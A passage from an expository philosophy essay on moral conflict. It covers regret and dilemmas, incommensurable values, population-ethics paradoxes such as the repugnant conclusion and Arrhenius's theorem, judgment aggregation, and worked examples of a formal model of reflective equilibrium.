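Williams's main argument was that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief, because the obligation that loses can persist. When a person discovers that two of their beliefs conflict, they learn that at least one is false, and they can drop it without missing it. But someone who can satisfy only one of two desires may go on wanting the other thing. Williams's example was Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play can lead the Greek fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter. Even if Agamemnon is convinced that he acted for the best, he may regret what he did to her. Williams thought many ethical theories couldn't explain this regret because they treat the losing obligation as if it had never existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued in another paper that a rational person has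 to regard conflicts of belief as something to eliminate, but needn't regard ethical conflicts that way.

Marcus made the stronger claim that when someone breaks a promise to prevent harm, the duty to keep it still stands, because they could have kept it. She therefore thought guilt was the right response.

The usual reply is that people can have good reason to feel terrible about something without having done wrong. The *Moral Dilemmas* entry borrows the case of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will feel intense regret about the pain, but she won't think she acted wrongly. Guilt, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong. So anyone who insists that Sartre's student should feel guilty whatever he does is assuming that he does wrong whatever he does, which is the point in dispute.

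An apology doesn't settle the matter either. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should make it up to whoever they let down, even though breaking it was right. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, also denies that a duty to explain or compensate is evidence of a genuine dilemma. Fives (2024) raises a related problem for Williams, who still has to explain why people should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated.

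I think these replies defeat the argument that regret shows there are two final obligations. But regret is still good evidence for the weaker claim that the losing value keeps its importance. The medic regrets the pain because pain still matters to her. If her conflict had been like a conflict between beliefs, deciding to operate would have shown her that the pain didn't matter. Daniel Statman's book *Moral Dilemmas* combines the two points. It argues that every dilemma has a right answer, but that acting on it often involves a moral loss that nothing can make up for. On this view, the loss explains the regret without any inconsistency in people's reasoning.

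### Many values and one scale

Isaiah Berlin thought that conflict between values was permanent. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described human goals as "many, not all of them commensurable", and said that grading them all on one scale would turn moral decisions into calculations a slide rule could perform. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he said that strict justice, for example, is incompatible with mercy, and spontaneity with careful planning. When such values clash within one person, he said, it doesn't follow that some are true and others false. He also rejected the idea that they might be reconciled in a perfect world, because people in a world where liberty and equality never conflicted would mean something else by those words.

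Marcus blamed conflicts on circumstances, but Berlin thought it was a necessary truth that people can't have everything. If Berlin was right, a rule requiring complete liberty and another requiring complete equality would fail even Marcus's easy test, because no possible society could obey both. But hardly anyone holds such rules. Most people think that liberty and equality both matter, which is not a contradiction, and Berlin himself recommended compromises that provide some of each.

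Monists, who believe that all values come down to one, can use those compromises against him. People weigh pay against free time, or honesty against kindness, every day, and it is hard to see how they could without a common measure. Williams answered that people regularly compare jobs, holidays and companions without such a measure, and reach conclusions they regard as rational. Paul Seabright, reviewing Williams's book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* in the London Review of Books, thought this needed a better defence than an appeal to people's experience.

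Seabright has a point, since people may not know how they reach their decisions. But the monist's conclusion doesn't follow either. Researchers could calculate a single score for each outcome in the war dilemma from people's answers, but that doesn't show that participants cared about some third thing besides the civilians and the soldiers. Everyday comparisons show that different values can sometimes be weighed against each other, but not that there is only one value or that every pair of options can be ranked.

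### Options that people can't rank

People who can't rank music against medicine, even when medicine pays slightly more, illustrate the main argument that some options can't be ranked. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a similar case, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry gives the general form, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. Applied to Raz's case, it goes like this:

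1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good either.

The last line follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If all four lines are true, none of the three familiar relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between law and music.

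Some philosophers reply that one career may be better without our knowing it. Suppose the legal career is worth 70 points and the musical career is worth somewhere between 60 and 80, but the person choosing doesn't know where. Raising the legal career's value to 71 won't help her decide. She will hesitate as Raz describes even if one career is better, so her hesitation is not enough to establish lines 1 and 3.

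Others, including John Broome, think the cause is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. "Better" may have borderline cases too. Then it would be neither true nor false that the legal career is better, but the small-improvement argument works only if it is false.

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang accepts that none of the three relations holds between the careers, but denies that they are therefore incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, besides being better, worse or equally good. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative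 than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with that last sculptor. Chang thinks a slight difference in one respect can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart can also be compared with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be on a par.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument for parity resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is as vague as "heap", a long series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion. The objection weakens Chang's argument but doesn't show that parity is impossible.

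Being unable to rank two options doesn't always create a moral dilemma. A person who can't rank two careers has no obligation to pursue both, and Raz thinks either choice is reasonable if neither option is worse. However, *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes an argument by Thomas Nagel that some conflicts may have no resolution because their sources of value can't always be compared.

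### What a complete ranking would add

If a conflict between values is not a contradiction, consistency alone doesn't require anyone to remove it. The person choosing a career can go on thinking that better pay would improve the legal career, and that the musical career is not better than, worse than or equal to the legal one at either salary. She could complete her ranking in five ways, by placing music above both versions of law, below both, between them, level with the better-paid version, or level with the other. All five rank the better-paid version of law above the other, and nothing else in her judgements favours one ranking over the rest.

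Some moral theorists ask for more than consistency. As *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* describes, they want a theory to be able to resolve every conflict between its principles, usually by ranking or weighting them or adding a decision procedure. This may have practical benefits, such as avoiding a series of trades that leaves a person worse off. But Sartre's student could meet the demand only by adopting a new rule for choosing between his mother and the war.

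How much a complete ranking would add depends on why the person couldn't rank the options. If she didn't know which career was better, she might discover a ranking that her values already implied. If "better" is vague, she would have to choose a cutoff that her values don't determine, as a doctor would in deciding how many hairs make a man bald. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, she would have to replace a correct judgement with a new one. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason for choosing one by committing themselves to it, in which case the added content would come from their will.

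Ranking a value against others could destroy it. Raz imagines someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks this is because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having that kind of relationship, not because companionship is worth more. On his view, a person who named a fair price would no longer be capable of such a relationship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on the social conventions a person has joined. Her objection is a problem if we want to know whether companionship and money are incomparable in themselves. It matters less if we want to know what a particular couple value, since the conventions of their marriage help determine that.

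## Can all firm moral convictions fit into one consistent theory?

Sartre's student can go on valuing both his mother and the war effort without contradicting himself. But some other sets of convictions do contradict each other, and anyone who holds all of them must give up at least one to be consistent. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which arises when people compare populations of different sizes (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984).

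### A paradox in three populations

Suppose numbers measure how well a person's life goes. A life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is very happy. The three populations below differ only in who exists and how well their lives go.

| | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 101, and 1,000 others at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 |
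| Z | The same 1,010 people, all at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |

A+ seems better than A because the original ten are slightly happier and the other thousand have lives worth living. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) supports this judgement with the general principle that one outcome is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer it out of self-interest. Some philosophers think that people who exist in only one of the outcomes shouldn't count, but even then A+ is better, because it is better for the ten.

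Z seems better than A+. The same people exist in both, but Z has higher total and average welfare, and perfect equality. As Huemer points out, anyone who disagrees must think that spreading welfare more evenly can make an outcome worse, and almost nobody thinks equality is bad in itself.

If "better" is transitive, Z must also be better than A. Yet many people are sure that it isn't better to have 1,010 people whose lives are barely worth living than ten people who are very happy. So these four claims can't all be true:

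1. A+ is better than A.
2. Z is better than A+.
3. "Better" is transitive.
4. Z is not better than A.

The argument works for a happy population of any size. If n people live at level h, and each of them is raised by one point while more than n(h − 1) people are added at level 1, the average is below 2, so moving everyone to level 2 raises the average. With ten people at level 100, this takes more than 990 newcomers, and with ten billion, more than 990 billion. Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

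In Parfit's own version of the paradox, the original people stay at 100 when the others join them. Huemer gave them an extra point to make the first claim harder to reject.

### Weaker assumptions

Someone could escape this contradiction by accepting the repugnant conclusion. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that a similar contradiction follows from a conviction that is harder to give up, which is that the very repugnant conclusion is false. According to the very repugnant conclusion, a population of very happy people is worse than a large enough population in which some people suffer terribly and everyone else has a life barely worth living, no matter how many suffer or how badly.

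Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, implies that a population in which many people suffer can be better than one in which everyone thrives. Ten people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000. A thousand people at −100 and 101,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001, so theirs is the better population. A person might accept the repugnant conclusion but reject this one because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

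Arrhenius's theorem says that no ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- A slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- A slight loss to any one person is acceptable if enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
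- There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Most of these conditions require very little. The last one, for instance, doesn't fix the number of excellent or terrible lives, so a person who accepts it may choose numbers as extreme as they like.

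The proof builds five populations and compares each with the next. Welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest at which life is worth living.

| | People | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many excellent lives and some terrible ones | Enough people have excellent lives instead of lives at level 3 to make up for the terrible ones |
| 2 | Fewer excellent lives, and some at level 3 | The excellent lives are at least as good as a huge number of extra lives at level 3 |
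| 3 | A huge number of lives at level 3 | Everyone is better off than anyone in population 4 |
| 4 | The same number of lives, at levels 1 and 2 | Enough people are at level 2 instead of level 1 to make up for losing the excellent lives |
| 5 | The excellent lives from population 1, and a huge number at level 1 | Adding lives worth living is at least as good as adding terrible ones |

The fifth population is then compared with the first. Population 3 is strictly better than population 4, so by transitivity population 1 is better than itself, which is impossible. The large losses in the table come from repeating the slight losses that the conditions allow.

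The theorem assumes that a finite number of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. Someone who thinks that no series of slight losses could turn an excellent life into a mediocre one can therefore keep all five conditions, although related theorems about risky choices don't need this assumption. The theorem doesn't assume that people can measure welfare in numbers or rank every pair of populations. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of the whole series of theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth.

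Arrhenius concludes that "our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent". This is true of anyone who accepts all five conditions and transitivity. A total utilitarian avoids the inconsistency by rejecting the last condition, but must then accept the very repugnant conclusion.

### What each way out gives up

Huemer gives up the conviction that Z is not better than A because he thinks it is the least reliable of the four. People may imagine living in each population and prefer to be one of the happy ten. They may mistake a life just above zero for one just below it. They are also bad at imagining large numbers and at seeing how small amounts add up. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after fifty folds, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

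These are plausible sources of error, but the small version of the paradox removes one of them. A large theatre could hold all 1,010 people in Z, so anyone who still thinks Z is no better than A isn't making a mistake about unimaginable numbers.

Accepting the repugnant conclusion also makes other common verdicts harder to maintain. Many people think one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, and Huemer regards this as another failure to see how small amounts add up. He also accepts that, as far as welfare is concerned, total welfare alone determines which population is better, which commits him to the very repugnant conclusion too.

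Other theories reject the claim that A+ is better than A. One ranks populations by average welfare, which is much lower in A+ than in A. But suppose we start with A and can add either one person at −10 or a thousand people at 1. The average falls to 90 in the first case and to about 2 in the second, so the theory implies that it is better to add the one person, whose life is worse than nothing.

On another theory, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 10, and makes the world worse if its welfare is below that level. A person at 1 then counts as −9, and a person in torment at −100 counts as −110. This makes 123 people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, a worse population than ten people in torment, because the first group totals −1,107 and the second −1,100.

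Parfit himself preferred to deny that Z is better than A+. He suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes an outcome worse even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people affected. This objection doesn't depend on equality being bad, so Huemer's defence of the second step doesn't fully answer it. But the objection implies that letting a few people hear Mozart could matter more than food and shelter for millions. It is also hard to explain why no amount of Haydn's music, which is only slightly inferior, could make up for the loss of Mozart's.

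#### Giving up transitivity

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) questions transitivity with an example about pain in which nobody comes into existence or disappears. He asks audiences whether it would be better to suffer a pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. He then asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the extra monthly bite, however long the lives are.

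These answers conflict if "better" is transitive. We can start with two years of torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder but much longer. According to the first answer, each change makes things worse. Eventually the pain is no more intense than one extra mosquito bite a month, but it lasts for most of a very long life. Transitivity then implies that the torture is better than the bites.

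Temkin suggests that transitivity could fail because the considerations that matter depend on which options we are comparing. One view he describes counts people who will exist in any case, but gives no credit for creating happy people. Newcomers count against an outcome only if they could have been better off. Compared with A, A+ benefits the original ten people and harms nobody, so A+ is better. A+ and Z contain the same people, so we can compare them by total welfare and equality, which makes Z better. But compared with A, Z lowers the ten from 100 to 2 and gets no credit for adding the other thousand, so A is better. This view keeps all three judgements and gives up only transitivity.

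Other kinds of reasoning also rely on transitivity. Temkin imagines someone choosing among seven cars by comparing two at a time and discarding the worse one. This method makes sense only if a discarded car can't be better than the final choice. Decision theory and much of economics assume transitivity too.

Giving it up also threatens another plausible principle, that two better things together are better than two worse ones, as Huemer shows. Suppose a car is better than a holiday, the holiday is better than a piano, the piano is better than a boat, and the boat is better than the car, and none of them affects the value of the others. The car and the piano together should be better than the holiday and the boat, because the car beats the holiday and the piano beats the boat. But the holiday and the boat should also be better than the car and the piano, because the holiday beats the piano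 and the boat beats the car. To avoid this result, someone who accepts the circle must deny the principle.

Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails, but he now thinks only that one of the premises must be given up. He compares himself to a juggler who can't keep all his balls in the air and can't bear to drop any of them. Arrhenius doubts that giving up transitivity would help. He says his theorems can be restated without it, in terms of what people ought to choose, and that they then lead to a moral dilemma in which every choice is wrong.

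#### Leaving some populations unranked

Incomparability is a better reply to Parfit's version of the paradox than to Huemer's. If the original ten stay at 100, many people will say only that adding the thousand doesn't make things worse. The two populations might then be incomparable, like the legal and musical careers, and Z could be better than the larger population without being better than A.

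In Huemer's version, the ten gain a point each, so anyone who says that A and A+ are incomparable must deny that one outcome is better than another when it is better for everyone who would exist in either. The conditions of Arrhenius's theorem also require some populations to be at least as good as others, so a person who calls those populations incomparable avoids the theorem only by rejecting a condition.

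A more radical response is to deny that one outcome can be better than another overall. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that things are only good in some way, such as good for a person or good for a purpose. On her view, it doesn't make sense to ask whether Z is better than A. But many ordinary claims, such as that it would be better if fewer people died in earthquakes, don't make sense either unless "better" means better for someone.

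#### Taking away the conclusion's veto

Twenty-nine philosophers and economists proposed a change of method instead. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), they agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They don't say whether the conclusion is true, or whether it would be desirable for a theory to avoid it. Someone who agrees with them can still believe that Z is no better than A, but can't reject a theory only because it implies that Z is better.

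The signatories reached this position by different routes. Some of them point out that even theories known for avoiding the repugnant conclusion imply something like it when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people in the past had lives with a welfare level of −10, and we can add either ten people at 100 or 100,000 people at 1. Adding the ten brings average welfare to about −8.9, while adding the 100,000 brings it to about 0.9, so even the average theory favours adding the 100,000.

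Zuber and colleagues also report that Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake" in a 2017 paper. He had come to think that people can't reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) likewise plays down the paradox's importance for both theory and policy.

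This proposal changes how people choose between the four claims, which still can't all be true. It makes total utilitarianism easier to defend, because the repugnant conclusion was one of the main reasons for rejecting it.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

A majority could support each claim in a paradox without any single person believing all of them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with three people who vote on two propositions, p and q, and on whether both are true.

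| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and denies that both are true. This can happen in court when three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. It can even happen when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety guard. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition has the support of two employees, but all three vote against giving up the rise.

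Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit consider groups whose members each accept either a proposition or its negation, never accept both, and accept whatever follows from their other judgements. They prove that no procedure can guarantee group judgements with the same three features if it also meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of members' judgements.
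- It treats all members alike.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgements on that proposition.

A group can avoid the contradiction by relaxing one of these demands. It can vote on p and q and accept whatever follows, including "p and q", even though two of the three voters reject it. It can let one member decide. It can accept only what everyone accepts, but then these three voters would have no collective view on any of the questions. Majority voting also gives consistent results if the number of members is odd and they can be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle.

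A consistent version of a population's values therefore depends partly on the procedure that produces it. If the group votes on p and on q first, it accepts both. If the same three voters, with the same views, vote on "p and q" and on p first, the group rejects "p and q" and accepts p, so it has to reject q.

Unlike these voters, at least some people in Temkin's audiences probably hold the conflicting views themselves. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people give the usual answer to each of his two questions. If so, at least 90 per cent give both usual answers. Those who also accept transitivity and apply their first answer to every step hold conflicting views. His figures are informal estimates from lectures, but they would have to be very wrong for the conflict to exist only between people.

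### How far the changes have to reach

These paradoxes don't affect whether Ben was wrong to read his flatmate's diary. The population paradox affects only judgements that compare outcomes with different numbers of people, and even then it may not affect many practical decisions. Huemer argues that a total utilitarian needn't aim for anything like Z, because crowding and scarce resources would reduce total welfare long before the population became that large.

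The pain example is closer to everyday life. Someone who thinks that no amount of inconvenience could be as bad as a death should want much lower speed limits, but few people do. They can either revise the principle and keep their views on driving, or keep the principle and drive very slowly.

Logic doesn't settle which conviction to give up. Any three of the four claims about the populations imply that the remaining one is false. The choice depends on which claims a person has most reason to trust, and Huemer, Temkin and Parfit have weighed them differently.

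A person who makes a small exception to keep nearly all her convictions can still be led to a population much like Z. She could say that adding people with worthwhile lives while benefiting everyone else is an improvement unless the newcomers are far worse off. This rules out the step from A to A+, but not a series of smaller steps. Starting again with ten people at 100, we can raise them to 101 and add ten more at 96, then put all twenty at 99, which increases both the total and the average. Each such round doubles the population and lowers the common welfare level by one point. After 96 rounds, everyone is at 4, and the newcomers were never more than five points worse off than the people already there.

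To stop before then, she has to reject one of the rounds. She could deny that adding newcomers below some level, such as 10, improves the world. This restores consistency without changing her verdicts on happier newcomers. But a life at 9 is worth living too, and she now has to explain why adding it doesn't improve the world when adding a life at 11 does.

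## How does systematising change a set of convictions, step by step?

The population paradoxes show that people have to give up some of their convictions, but logic doesn't determine which ones. Many moral philosophers choose with a method that Nelson Goodman first described for logic, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman thought that people justify rules of deduction and the particular inferences they accept by checking each against the other. They amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this looked circular but called the circle a virtuous one. The philosopher Andreas Freivogel took the title of his thesis, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), from that phrase.

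John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium. He wanted people to start only from what he called considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person makes these when reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer (unlike a landlord judging rent control).

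These descriptions leave out how much a person should give up for the sake of a better principle. Someone whose favourite principle fits eight of her ten convictions could drop the other two or look for a more complicated principle that fits all ten. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into formulas that a computer can apply, which makes it possible to trace each change to its cause.

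### Three scores and a weighted sum

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and the logical relations between them. A person's convictions are her acceptances and rejections of sentences on the list, and she may have no view on the rest. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves. Convictions and theory together receive three scores, each with a maximum of 1.

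Account measures how well the theory matches the convictions. The theory receives one penalty point for each conviction it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 penalty points for each sentence it settles but the person has no view on.

account = 1 − (penalty points ÷ number of sentences on the list)²

Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a little.

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the content)²

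Faithfulness compares the person's present convictions with those she started with. It uses the same formula as account, with one penalty point for each starting conviction that she has dropped or reversed and none for new convictions.

The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum in which the three weights add up to 1:

Z = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

The person first chooses the theory that gives the highest Z with her current convictions. She then keeps that theory and chooses the convictions that give the highest Z with it. The program breaks ties at random. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops, because every change raises Z and there are finitely many combinations of theory and convictions. If no other combination would score higher, and her convictions are exactly the content of her theory, she has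 reached what Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium.

### Reversing the verdict on the switch

A small trolley example in Freivogel (2023), *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, shows the process at work. The list has four sentences:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. The bystander at the switch may divert the trolley.
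3. The bystander on the footbridge must not push the man.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

The person starts with the first three as her convictions and has no view on the fourth. Her convictions are consistent with each other. The fourth sentence is a general principle that implies her verdicts on the judge and the footbridge but contradicts her verdict on the switch. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. The formulas then give these scores:

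| Theory | Convictions | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three verdicts | The three verdicts | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| The principle | The three verdicts | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The principle | The principle and all it implies | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She could use her three verdicts as three principles, which would match her convictions almost perfectly. The single principle matches them less well, but its higher systematicity more than makes up for that, so she adopts it. If she then keeps her old verdict on the switch, the score Z is 0.966. If she suspends judgement about the switch, it is 0.991. If she decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley, it is 0.994, so she adopts that verdict. After that, no change to the theory or the convictions would raise the score.

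Reversing the verdict scores higher than suspending judgement only because both carry the same one-point penalty for faithfulness. When Freivogel measures how far apart two people's convictions are, he counts a contradiction as twice as large a difference as a gap, where only one of them holds a view. If the faithfulness penalty were weighted the same way, the reversal would score 0.975 and the person would suspend judgement.

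Consistency didn't require any of this. She could have kept all three verdicts, concluded that the principle was false, and had a theory that matched her convictions exactly. Account and faithfulness would both have been 1, and Z would have been 0.9125. Z would have fallen short of 1 only because her theory would have needed three principles to settle four sentences, which lowers systematicity. If systematicity had no weight, keeping all three verdicts would score 1, however she divided the weight between account and faithfulness.

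The result also depends on which principles are on the list. Suppose the list included a principle like Thomson's original one about redirecting existing threats, which implied all three verdicts and that the fourth sentence is false. The person could adopt it as her only principle, keep every conviction and score 1 on all three measures. The model can be used to work out what she would give up by adopting a given principle, but not to come up with a better one.

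Thomson later changed her mind in the same direction as Freivogel's imaginary person, arguing in 2008 that a bystander must not divert the trolley. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructed her argument and concluded that her change of verdict could be defended but her position as a whole had not reached an equilibrium.

### Losing a conviction that nothing contradicts

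Beisbart and colleagues give an example with five convictions and two rival principles. Their sentences are abstract letters, but these moral judgements have the same logical structure:

| Starting conviction | Implied by "always save the most lives"? | Implied by "never kill an innocent person"? |
|---|---|---|
| A health budget should go where it saves the most lives | Yes | No verdict |
| The bystander may throw the switch | Yes | Contradicted |
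| It is wrong to kill five people to save one | Yes | Yes |
| The bystander must not push the man | Contradicted | Yes |
| A doctor must not kill a dying patient who asks for it | No verdict | Yes |

The five convictions are consistent, and none implies another. Each principle explains three of them, contradicts one and leaves one out. The principles contradict each other, so no theory can include both. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The person's convictions then change as follows:

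1. She adopts a theory with two principles, "never kill an innocent person" and her conviction about the health budget, which serves as its own explanation. Z is 0.970. Using all five convictions as principles would have scored only 0.818.
2. She adjusts her convictions to the theory. She now thinks that the bystander must not throw the switch, and Z rises to 0.987.
3. She removes the budget principle from her theory. Account falls slightly because the theory no longer explains her view on budgets, but a theory with one principle is more systematic. Z rises to 0.991.
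4. She gives up her view on budgets, which her theory no longer explains. Z rises to 0.992, and no further change improves it.

The process reversed one conviction and removed another, although the original five were consistent. It removed the budget conviction because that conviction had no connection to the rest of her theory, even though the principle against killing didn't contradict it and she had found no evidence against it.

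Her conviction about the budget survived the first step only because the formula uses squares, so each further mismatch lowers account more when a theory already fits badly. Leaving the budget out at the first step would have lowered account by 0.086. By the third step her other convictions fitted perfectly, and the same omission lowered account by only 0.020. The changes she made to improve the fit had therefore reduced the loss from abandoning a conviction she had just protected.

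Chance also plays a part, because at the first step "always save the most lives", together with the conviction about the dying patient, ties with the theory she chose. If the program picks that theory instead, she keeps her views on the budget and the switch, decides that the bystander may push the man, and loses her view on the dying patient. Freivogel's thesis lists both end states. They share only one of her starting convictions, that it is wrong to kill five people to save one.

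The step-by-step process doesn't always find the best result, because each step examines only combinations that keep the current theory or the current convictions. Freivogel calculates that this small example allows 1,163 theories and 2,186 sets of convictions, or about 2.5 million combinations. Still, when Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting sets with the same principles and weights, 95 per cent of the runs ended in a combination that no other could beat. Three quarters of these were full equilibria.

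### What the weights decide

Both examples give faithfulness a weight of only 0.10. Neither Goodman nor Rawls requires that number. Beisbart and colleagues write that the literature has never specified the weights, and they leave open whether the method itself fixes them, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person chooses their own. Freivogel chose his weights after searching for values that would often lead to full equilibria. That is a sensible way to choose settings for a simulation, but it isn't evidence that people should care so little about the convictions they start with.

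The formulas in the 2021 paper's appendix show how much the weights matter. In the trolley example, a theory that keeps all three verdicts loses a quarter of a point of systematicity, while reversing the switch verdict loses a sixteenth of a point of faithfulness. Keeping all three scores higher than reversing one only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. Account must also have more than four times the weight of systematicity, or the highest score goes to accepting the principle while keeping a verdict that contradicts it.

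One of the alternative settings in the appendix to Freivogel's paper meets both conditions, with weights of 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness. Keeping all three verdicts then scores 0.975 and reversing the switch verdict scores 0.9725, so the person rejects the principle and changes nothing else.

In the example with five convictions, a small change in the weights would save the budget conviction. Dropping it at the fourth step raises the score only if faithfulness has less than a third of the weight of account. With account at 0.35, that threshold is about 0.117, just above the 0.10 that Beisbart and colleagues used for faithfulness. If faithfulness has a weight above the threshold, the person keeps her conviction about budgets, even though her theory doesn't explain it.

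A theory that implied all five convictions would need five principles. It would beat the two-principle theory and adjusted convictions of the second step only if faithfulness had more than fifteen times the weight of systematicity. So a person who gives systematicity even modest weight has to change at least one conviction.

Squaring the penalties is also a choice. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested versions of the model that add up the penalties without squaring them. According to the summary of their results, the outcome in these versions depends on whether account or faithfulness has more weight. If account does, the best convictions always match the theory exactly. If faithfulness does, every starting conviction survives in the best states, even when the theory fails to explain it.

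### Whether different people end up in the same place

Two examples can't show how the process behaves in general, so Freivogel ran it on 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences. He used two random starting points for each set, which made 26,000 runs. The sentences had no content, and he kept the weights from the trolley example.

Only 13,621 of the runs reached a full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77 per cent) had a single possible outcome. In the rest, random choices between equally good options could lead the same person to different full equilibria.

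People with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) the two equilibria were the same. Agreement would probably be rarer among three or more people, or on a topic with more than seven sentences.

The process still removed a lot of variety. For 30 of the random examples, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting sets. In the median example, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different end states. He takes this as an answer to critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. The answer is only partial, because in all 30 examples every sentence appeared in at least one end state and its negation appeared in another, though almost no single starting set led to both.

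Systematicity, the demand for a few broad principles, seems to be what makes people's convictions converge. When Freivogel raised its weight to 0.55 and lowered that of account to 0.35, the median number of end states fell from 22 to 16. With the weights that preserve all three trolley verdicts, it rose to 55. Systematicity rules out most sets of convictions, so people from many different starting points end up at the ones that remain. More agreement therefore comes with larger changes to what people originally believed.

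Systematising can make two people's convictions incompatible even if they were compatible at the start. Freivogel called two sets of convictions compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent among the resulting pairs of end states, but 17 per cent of the pairs that began as compatible became incompatible. This can happen when the only theories that would explain both people's convictions need too many principles. Each person then picks a simpler theory, and the two theories contradict each other.

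#### Considering one case at a time

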